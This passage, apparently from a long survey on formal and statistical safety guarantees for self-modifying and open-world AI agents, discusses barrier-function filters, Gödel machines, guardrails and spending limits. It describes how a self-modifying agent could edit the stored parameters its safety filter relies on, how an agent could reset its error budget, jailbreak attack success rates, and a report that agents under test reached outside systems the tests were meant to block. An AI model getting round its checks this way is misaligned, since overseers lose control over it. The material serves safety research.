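Full retraining failed on every third obstacle within its two-hour limit. Where retraining succeeded, repair was 17.3 times faster on average, but that is the mean of only three ratios, ranging from 3.5 to 26. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16% less reward than the originals. The new guarantee starts only once the repair is complete, so the system needs somewhere safe to wait.

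Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield that intervened every time the system came near an obstacle. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, the shield used 573 seconds of computing time, and 97% of runs succeeded. Repair took 96 seconds in total, and every run succeeded.

Other methods reduce the work of checking an updated network. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) stores the intermediate results of a verified proof and trains the network further in a way likely to preserve them. An independent checker can then confirm each stored step without repeating the full verification. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) retrains a policy and its certificate on failures found by a monitor, but notes that this can't guarantee correctness for unknown dynamics without further assumptions. Cao and colleagues report the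 same limitation for retraining on counterexamples in random systems.

### What the system must not be able to edit

A self-modifying agent might be able to change the filter as well as its own policy. If the braking car's maximum braking is 5 m/s², its filter requires braking of 2.5 m/s² at 50 m and 20 m/s. If the agent changes that stored maximum to 10 m/s², the filter calculates a margin of 30 m instead of 10 m and requires no braking. The filter still runs as written, but the car's next step now depends on a number that the proof treated as fixed.

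The designer can add the filter's code, the verifier's code and the agent's own program to the modelled state. Editing code then becomes an action like any other, and the invariant set must contain only states whose code keeps the system inside the set. But the number of possible programs is enormous, and no general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do. In practice, edits have to stay within a class the verifier can handle, such as new weights for a network of fixed shape. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes an edit outside that class, in which a repair tool fixed a controller by attaching a small patch network. The verifier didn't support the new architecture, so it couldn't check the result.

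The alternative is to put these parts beyond the agent's reach, for example on a separate computer that it can't write to. The world model then includes the assumption that no action changes them, and the guarantee depends on this assumption as much as on the strength of the brakes. The method in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires such a protected layer to contain the evaluator, access to the test data, the code that issues certificates and the record of the error budget. If the agent could reset that record, it could use the same budget repeatedly.

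Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, keeps the language model frozen. The agent may change only its prompts, tools and settings, and a small adapter that chooses among written strategy instructions. This restriction makes the size of each policy change measurable. Sengupta measures the change from one round to the next, but the slack calculation would need the distance from the last certified version.

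### Gödel machines and Löb's theorem

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* (2003) is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. The program starts with a formal description of its own code, its surroundings and a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes. It makes a change only after proving that the change is more useful than keeping its current code and continuing to search for better changes. The proof can account for uncertainty if the formal description contains probabilities. According to *Statistical Gödel Machines*, the practical difficulty is obtaining the model and the proof for a complex learning system.

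There is also a logical difficulty, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same $T$. To approve the successor in advance, the agent has to prove the following for every action $a$ that the successor might take:

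> If $T$ proves that $a$ is safe, then $a$ is safe.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that $T$ can prove this sentence only if it can also prove that $a$ is safe. If $T$ proved the sentence for an unsafe action, it would therefore also prove that the unsafe action is safe. So the agent can't approve the successor's rule as a whole. It would have to prove for itself that each action is safe, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find proofs the agent hasn't found.

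The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system if $T$ proves that everything provable in the weaker system is true. But that successor can trust only a successor that uses a still weaker system, and after enough generations the system is too weak to be useful.

The handover condition avoids the obstacle because it doesn't require general trust in the new policy's reasoning. The verifier checks one function, $B_2$, and people vouch for the verifier. The obstacle returns if the system is to replace the verifier with an equally powerful one, but it needn't arise for a verifier that handles only a limited kind of statement, such as polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, because ordinary mathematics can prove that its rules are sound.

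### Statistical tests in place of proofs

Several recent proposals replace the Gödel machine's proof with a test on data. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, each proposed update competes with the current version on fresh examples. The test bets against the hypothesis that the update brings no improvement, and accepts the update only if the play money reaches $1/\alpha_k$, where $\alpha_k$ is the error allowance for the $k$-th test. With

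$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

the allowances add up to $\delta$ however many tests there are. The probability of ever accepting an update that doesn't improve the average score is then at most $\delta$. For $\delta=5\%$, the money must reach 40 in the first test, 2,200 in the tenth and 202,000 in the hundredth.

The paper's 2026 revision tests this by choosing settings for a numerical integration method in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When a small preliminary test was enough for acceptance, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one update that brought no improvement. The full method accepted no such update in any run, and its final version solved 77.7% of tasks instead of 75.8%, but the method needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing every update at a flat 5% level did equally well with fewer evaluations. In a second set of simulations, the shared budget did reduce the share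 of runs with a false acceptance, from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Almost all of this reduction was in updates that had no effect, not in harmful ones.

The guarantee also limits how long the system can keep improving. Suppose the evidence from each test is limited, so that no result is more than 1,000 times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless update. The system then accepts update $k$ with probability at most $1{,}000\,\alpha_k$, so with a total budget of 5% it accepts at most 50 updates on average over all time. To keep improving indefinitely, it has to gather more and more evidence per update.

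Sengupta combines several such tests in one architecture, but only conjectures that the underlying guarantees still hold when the agent generates the data used to judge it. In his programming experiments, he left out the test of edits to the agent's prompts and tools because it took too long, so the results provide little evidence of how well that test works.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a milder criterion. Over a fixed number of rounds, it limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad, meaning that they lower the average score by at least a chosen tolerance. On question-answering and programming benchmarks, 45.6% of accepted updates lowered the score when any apparent gain was enough for acceptance, compared with 2.8% under the paper's method. However, a 5% limit still allows about five bad updates per hundred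 accepted.

Losses within the tolerance can also add up. If the tolerance is one percentage point, 50 accepted updates that each lose 0.9 points would lower the score by 45 points without any of them counting as bad. This is the same mistake as measuring slack from the latest policy. Statisticians who study approval rules for medical software call this gradual decline *bio-creep*, and comparing updates with the original version would reveal it. Gao and colleagues found no such decline in their experiments, where the largest drop averaged 0.05 points.

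Reinforcement learning has similar tests for policies. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) tests updates with an error allowance that halves every round, so that, with a stated probability, every accepted update raises the expected return. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *policy certificates*, which bound how far the current policy's expected return falls below the best possible return. An operator can wait to deploy a policy until that bound is small enough.

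| Method | What it limits | Period |
|---|---|---|
| *Statistical Gödel Machines* | The probability of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement | Unlimited |
| Gao and colleagues | The expected share of bad updates among the accepted ones | A fixed number of rounds |
| *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* | The probability of ever accepting an update that doesn't raise the expected return | Unlimited |
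| *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* | The gap between the current policy's expected return and the best possible | Each episode |
| Supermartingale handover | The probability of ever leaving the safe set | Unlimited |

Only the handover limits the escape probability. An update can raise the average score while making the system more dangerous. Suppose a crash subtracts 1,000 points from a run's score and happens in one run out of 10,000. An update that doubles the crash rate lowers the average score by 0.1 points, so if it gains 0.2 points elsewhere, a test of the average score should accept it.

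A test could compare escape probabilities instead, but it would need too much data when escapes are rare. Checking a limit of one in a million would take about three million runs without an escape for every update, and each run has to end. A designer can use a statistical test to decide whether a new policy is worth installing, and a filter or a handover condition to limit the escape probability. If the test then accepts a bad update, the system performs worse, but the bound still holds.

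## Can a state and a safe set be defined for an AI agent in the open world?

A filter or a handover condition can limit the escape probability only after someone has defined the state and the safe set. For the reserve, the state is a number of units, and every number above zero is safe. An AI agent that browses websites, writes code and sends messages has no obvious state, and people disagree about which of its effects are acceptable.

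### What a certificate needs

Every certificate described so far depends on four things:

1. **A state that predicts the next step.** The state and the action together have to determine the possible next states, and also their probabilities if the guarantee is a probability.
2. **A safe set that someone can check.** There has to be a way to decide whether any given state is acceptable.
3. **A limit on what the surroundings can do.** This can be a bounded disturbance, a known noise distribution or a set of possible behaviours.
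4. **A safe action that is always available.** The braking car can brake fully, and the warehouse robot can turn back at FAR.

For a language model that only writes text, the text so far is almost a perfect state. Together with the model's weights and the sampling settings, it determines the exact probability of every next *token* (a word or part of a word). Once the model can open web pages, what it reads next also depends on the pages, which aren't part of that state. The safe set is hard to define even for plain text, because whether a chemistry lesson is dangerous can depend on who reads it.

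Several groups have applied barrier functions to language models and agents anyway. They differ mainly in what they take as the state.

### Vectors inside the network

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, turns each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. After the last layer, the last token's vector determines the probability of each possible next token. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025) treat these vectors as the state, and depth in the network as time. A classifier adds the predicted token to the text and scores the toxicity of the result. The safe set contains the states whose score is below a threshold, and the barrier function $h$ is the threshold minus the score.

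Silvestre and colleagues alter the network so that a controller can move the first token's vector freely. This vector affects the last token's vector only through attention, the mechanism that lets tokens influence each other, so the control doesn't appear in the first derivative of $h$. The braking car has the same problem when $h$ is the distance to the wall, and the remedy in both cases is a high-order barrier function. They prove that $h$ is a valid high-order barrier function for almost every choice of attention weights, provided the classifier's score is smooth and has a nonzero slope at the edge of the safe set and just outside it.

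The theorem shows that a suitable control action exists, but it doesn't limit how large that action may need to be. It also approximates the layers as a continuous motion. Silvestre and colleagues leave the controller's design to others and report no experiment.

Time here runs from the model's first layer to its last, so a guarantee for "all later time" covers the choice of only one token. The model then adds that token to the text and begins a new pass from a new initial state. The theorem applies to the new pass only if that state is also in the safe set, which the theorem doesn't prove.

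### Activations from one token to the next

In *BARRIERSTEER*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) instead treat each token as one time step. Their state $z_t$ is the vector of activations at one layer of the network for the latest token. They collect these vectors from texts labelled safe or unsafe and train neural networks $b_1,\dots,b_K$ on them. Every $b_k$ should be nonnegative on the safe examples, and at least one should be negative on each unsafe example.

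While the model writes, a filter replaces the latest change in the activations with the closest permitted change $u$:

$$\min_u\ \lVert u-(z_t-z_{t-1})\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b_k(z_{t-1})\cdot u+\alpha\,b_k(z_{t-1})\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every } k .$$

This is an ordinary barrier-function filter with the world model $\dot z=u$, in which the filter can move the activations in any direction at any speed, so a safe action is easy to find. Tran and colleagues prove that activations that start in the safe set stay there. The proof assumes continuous motion, but real activations jump from one token to the next. They acknowledge that language models aren't true dynamical systems and that the guarantee may not fully hold in practice.

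The experiment used 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection for training and 80 others for testing. The attack figures are averages over nine attack methods. The maths score is the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Successful attacks, original | Successful attacks, steered | Maths score, original | Maths score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
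| Gemma-2-9b | 19.5% | 0.0% | 74.2% | 73.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 1.1% | 64.2% | 64.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 0.4% | 20.9% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 24.9% | 9.7% |

Steering stopped nearly all the attacks. The smallest model's maths score fell by more than half, although three other steering methods also cut it to 12% or 13%. All four models are small and about two years old or older, so the results may not carry over to current models.

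The theorem covers a version of the filter that merges all the constraints into one function, but the attack experiment used a simpler version that enforces only the two most violated constraints, so these results can't be attributed to the theorem. In a separate test with 14 categories of harm, the unsteered Qwen model gave unsafe responses in 22.8% of cases, compared with 10.6% for the simpler version and 1.8% for the merged version.

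### When a classifier defines the safe set

Both methods use a learned classifier to define the safe set. Let $C$ be the set of states that the classifier accepts. Then

$$\Pr(\text{harm})\ \le\ \Pr(\text{the system ever leaves } C)+\Pr(\text{harm occurs while it is in } C).$$

A barrier function can make the first term zero. The second term depends on the classifier's mistakes, and proving that $C$ is invariant does not reduce it. These mistakes add up over many responses, even if the model never leaves $C$.

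Tran and colleagues state that activations the barrier accepts can still produce unsafe text, so the guarantee covers the hidden representation and not the meaning of the words. Even the measured attack rates depend on a classifier, which HarmBench uses to label responses as harmful or not.

The filter may also make mistakes more likely. It makes the smallest change that satisfies the constraints, so corrected states tend to lie near the edge of $C$, where the classifier has little margin for error. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the general problem as *Goodhart's law*. A measurable proxy for harm may work well in normal situations but stop tracking harm once a system optimises against it.

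### Consequences in a simulator

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues define failure as an outcome in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget. A margin $\ell$ measures how far the world is from failure. The agent sees only a text description of the world, so the guardrail's state is an encoding of the recent observations and actions. The ideal safe set contains the encoded states from which some policy avoids failure forever. This is the viability kernel from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with encoded text in place of positions and speeds.

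The researchers approximate this set with reinforcement learning in a simulator. They train a small language model, ReGuard, to estimate a safety value $Q$ for each action. If the proposed action has a positive value, the guardrail allows it. Otherwise the guardrail replaces it with the action that has the highest value, whereas most guardrails for language models can only refuse.

The training target is

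$$Q=(1-\gamma)\,\ell_{+}+\gamma\min\big\{\ell_{+},\ \max Q_{+}\big\},$$

where $\ell_+$ is the margin at the next step, $\max Q_+$ is the value of the best action there, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The factor $\gamma$ makes the training converge, but it also brings back a time horizon. Suppose the margin is 1 for the next $n$ steps, and then an unavoidable failure takes it to $-1$ for good. The exact solution is $Q=1-2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma=0.99$ this is positive for $n\ge 69$, so even a perfectly trained guardrail would accept a state from which failure is certain. A $\gamma$ closer to 1 moves the limit further away.

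In the driving experiment, an agent steered a simulated vehicle past obstacles, using a text that listed their distances and angles.

| Guardrail in control | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, trained on text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, prompted | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard flagged only 56% of the actions after which its fallback policy failed, so it overestimated its ability to recover. No theorem covers the trained guardrail. The method also needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, which Pandya and colleagues describe as an open challenge for many kinds of agent.

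In the shopping experiment, the agent had to get a cart's total below $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded on seven of eight carts, and a prompted Llama model with eight billion parameters succeeded on five. With only eight carts, these differences are weak evidence.

One of the carts shows how an agent can lose its last safe option before anything has gone wrong. It held seven items priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. The Llama model removed the $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47 items first. With two removals left, the cheapest pair it could still keep cost $34.00 + $16.99 = $50.99, so it would have to exceed the $50 budget by at least 99 cents. Its final cart cost $118.98.

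### Robots that infer their own rules

For a robot, position and heading are a natural state, but the safe set may depend on what things mean. A robot can physically drive past a wet floor sign or through a line of traffic cones. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to infer such rules during operation. Their system, CORE, works in four steps:

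1. The vision-language model looks at the camera image and lists rules such as "stay out of the area around the wet floor sign".
2. A second model finds the sign and the floor in the image.
3. A depth camera places the safe and unsafe areas on a map with cells 20 cm wide. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the observations there were safe.
4. A barrier-function filter, with the distance to the nearest unsafe cell as $h$, keeps the robot in the safe area. The robot can always satisfy the filter by standing still.

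In simulation, the ordinary controller would have broken a rule in 30 runs, and CORE prevented this in 28 of them. A version that wrote its rules before seeing the surroundings prevented five violations, and plain obstacle avoidance prevented none. On a real four-legged robot, CORE prevented 13 of 15 violations. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute every failure to the inferred rules or their placement on the map, not to the barrier function. In one hospital run, the model listed a bin and a table but missed a wet floor sign visible in the image.

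The paper also claims that the probability of ever entering an unsafe area is at most 10%. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest unsafe area that the robot hasn't detected. Up to scaling, the proof uses the function

$$B=\frac{a}{r+a}$$

with a positive constant $a$. $B$ is 1 when the robot enters such an area and close to 0 when it is far away. If $B$ starts at no more than 6.7% and never rises on average, Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever entering an undetected area to 6.7%. The remaining 3.3% allows for surroundings in which the model can't recognise the hazards at all.

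The proof lets $B$ rise on average when it is low, as long as its mean stays within the limit at each step. A limit on the mean at each step isn't enough to produce an e-process, as the independent draws of 0 or 2 showed, although a footnote calls the result one. Suppose the robot comes to one new hazard after another and has a 6.7% chance of entering each. The mean of $B$ can stay within the limit throughout, yet after ten hazards the robot has a 50% chance of having entered at least one. The 10% figure comes from a calculation for a single obstacle straight ahead, so it is more plausible as a limit for one encounter than for a lifetime.

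That calculation also assumes that each check takes about 3 seconds, which would let the robot check the scene three times while it covers 4 metres. But inferring the rules alone took a measured 4.4 seconds, so at its top speed of 0.35 m/s the robot has time for only two checks.

The four approaches compare as follows.

| Work | State | Source of the safe set | Proved | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
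| Silvestre and colleagues | Token vectors during one pass | Toxicity classifier | A suitable control action exists | Nothing |
| Tran and colleagues | Activations at one layer | Networks trained on labelled texts | Activations stay in the accepted set, in a simplified model | At most 1.1% of attacks succeed |
| Pandya and colleagues | Encoded text history | Failures in a simulator | Nothing about the trained guardrail | 18.8% of drives fail |
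| Ravichandran and colleagues | Position and heading | Vision-language model and depth camera | The robot stays in the mapped area, if updates never make its current position unsafe | 28 of 30 violations prevented in simulation, 13 of 15 on a real robot |

### A spending limit outside the agent

A complete certificate is plausible if the safe set concerns a quantity that ordinary software controls. Suppose an agent buys office supplies and may spend $500 in total. The only way it can pay is through a payment service on a computer that it can't change. The service keeps two numbers, the amount spent, $s$, and the amount reserved for approved payments that haven't gone through yet, $q$. It approves a new payment of $p$ dollars only if

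$$s+q+p\ \le\ 500 .$$

The invariant set contains all states with $s+q\le 500$, where neither number is negative. Four kinds of event can change the state or leave it as it is:

- An approval raises $q$ by $p$, and the check keeps the sum at or below 500.
- A completed payment moves up to $p$ dollars from $q$ to $s$ and releases the rest, so the sum doesn't rise.
- A cancellation lowers $q$.
- A refusal changes nothing.

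By induction, the agent never spends more than $500, however long it runs. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its purchases, so it covers an agent that keeps learning or obeys instructions hidden in a malicious web page. All four requirements hold. Two numbers are enough to predict whether the next payment breaks the limit, and anyone can check the safe set by addition. Sellers may do anything except collect more than the approved amount. Refusing a payment is always possible and keeps the total within the limit.

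The guarantee still depends on the details of the model. If the service ignored $q$ and the agent had spent $440, two requests for $40 that arrived together would both pass, and the total would reach $520. A delivery fee or a change in the exchange rate can push the final charge above the approved amount, so the service must refuse the difference or reserve enough to cover it. If a seller offers credit, the agent can run up debts that neither number includes. A limit of $500 a month is a different guarantee, because the total again depends on the period and can reach $6,000 in a year.

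The proof also assumes that the agent has no other way to pay. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems that the tests were supposed to block, so a boundary assumed in the model may not hold in practice.

In the shopping experiment, such a service with a $50 limit would have refused every cart over budget, including the $118.98 one, and the user would have received nothing. Adding a learned guardrail like ReGuard makes refusals rarer, and its mistakes can't break the limit.

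### From a spending limit to "causes no serious harm"

The certificate for the spending limit doesn't stop the agent from buying something dangerous for $20. If we instead require that the agent cause no serious harm, each of the four conditions becomes a problem.

In the open world, the payment service's two numbers no longer predict whether an agent will cause harm. For example, whether a purchase of fertiliser leads to harm depends on who receives it and what they intend, perhaps months later. Two agents with identical records can have very different effects, so the state would have to include large parts of the world outside the agent's computer.

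There is also no agreed test for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed. A rule that the chatbot must never give advice it *believes* to be harmful would avoid some of these problems, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

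It is also hard to bound what other people might do. Someone could misuse almost any output, and an attacker will look for any kinds of misuse that the model leaves out.

Finally, the agent may have no action that keeps everyone safe. An agent can refuse to make a payment without causing harm, but an agent steering a car can't just stop steering. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want such systems to have a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state. A backup can't help after some actions, such as publishing a password or dangerous instructions, because nothing the agent does later can make them secret again.

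Many useful requirements lie between these two cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a computer that provably nobody can log into without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. They also point out that designers can sometimes specify safety for a whole system when they can't specify it for a part. For example, "the car doesn't hit anything" is easier to formalise than "the camera software recognises every object correctly".

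The paper ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked, from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything that humans might want, in all contexts). The spending limit is at level 3, a handwritten specification of a limited property. CORE is closest to level 2, in which an opaque AI system interprets instructions in ordinary language. Level 4 combines formal logic with learned components that represent human concepts. The spending limit ranks below level 4 even though it is much easier to prove.

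### Six levels of world model

In machine learning, "world model" often means a model that an AI system learns for its own use. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes the appeal of giving AI systems an internal representation of the world. A certificate needs a description of the world that a verifier can reason about and, ideally, that people can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for such a description by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

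| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the design of the system |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it finds models written by people, such as those in the scientific literature, credible enough |
| 3 | One or more causal models with probabilities, perhaps made with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
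| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Levels 0 and 5 both do without a model, level 0 because nobody has stated the assumptions and level 5 because the proof doesn't need any. A designer can mix levels within one system, for example by using a strong model of the sensors and a weaker one of the people nearby. The proof for the spending limit is close to level 5 for the agent's behaviour, but it still needs an accurate model of the payment service.

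Engineers can write adequate models by hand for settings they know or control, such as aircraft control. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this may be impossible for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. They suggest that language models could write these models as readable programs, although making the programs' predictions accurate would be difficult. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

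The paper notes that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. It uses the term *nondeterminism* for modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities. For example, suppose an agent may make payments above $100 only after a manager approves them. The model allows the manager to approve, refuse or not reply, and a verifier checks that the agent obeys the rule in all three cases.

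This works because the rule concerns the agent's response to the manager. We can't use the same model to show that the manager approves only sensible payments, because it allows the manager to approve everything. An agent that only gives advice can guarantee even less. If the model allows a driver to ignore any advice, the agent can't guarantee a safe journey. In another experiment by Pandya and colleagues, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by a language model, and its advice cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, failures fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%.

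### Can anyone build such models?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that a state and a safe set can be defined for an AI agent in the open world. Formal proofs work on completely specified systems of rules, and he argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set. Even with complete rules, software would struggle to obtain accurate enough data about the state of the world. Structural engineers use formal models to estimate how much load a bridge can bear, but Dickson thinks guaranteed safe AI would have to go far beyond such methods.

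In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that a proof about a network's numerical outputs falls far short of a proof about their effects, because reality is complicated and partly unknown. He adds that even a proof about the outputs may not apply to the program that runs if the proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the position paper's authors, calls these the two most substantive critiques. The position paper has three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model.

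The model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This avoids overstating safety, but the guarantee may be too weak to use. If the designer assigns a 5% probability to theories under which an action might be catastrophic, and can't rule them out, the worst-case bound on the risk can't be below 5%.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require accurate predictions. If such a system is possible, they say, then accurate enough world models are possible too. But the system needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose. The system's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can audit. And an agent can cause a serious accident without making good predictions.

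Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write down enough of them to prove an agent harmless.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the urgent need for guarantees on current or near-future AI to argue that they are important. The commenter calls it "risible" to claim that useful and sound approximations are feasible. The spending limit supports the point about feasibility, since it works because the payment service is a closed domain.

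A reply under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts most of Dickson's points but draws a different conclusion. Its writer, who has worked with one of the position paper's authors, expects much more powerful adversaries over the next decade and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. Such systems would find certificates and check proofs faster, but the missing facts about cells, companies and people would still have to come from observation.
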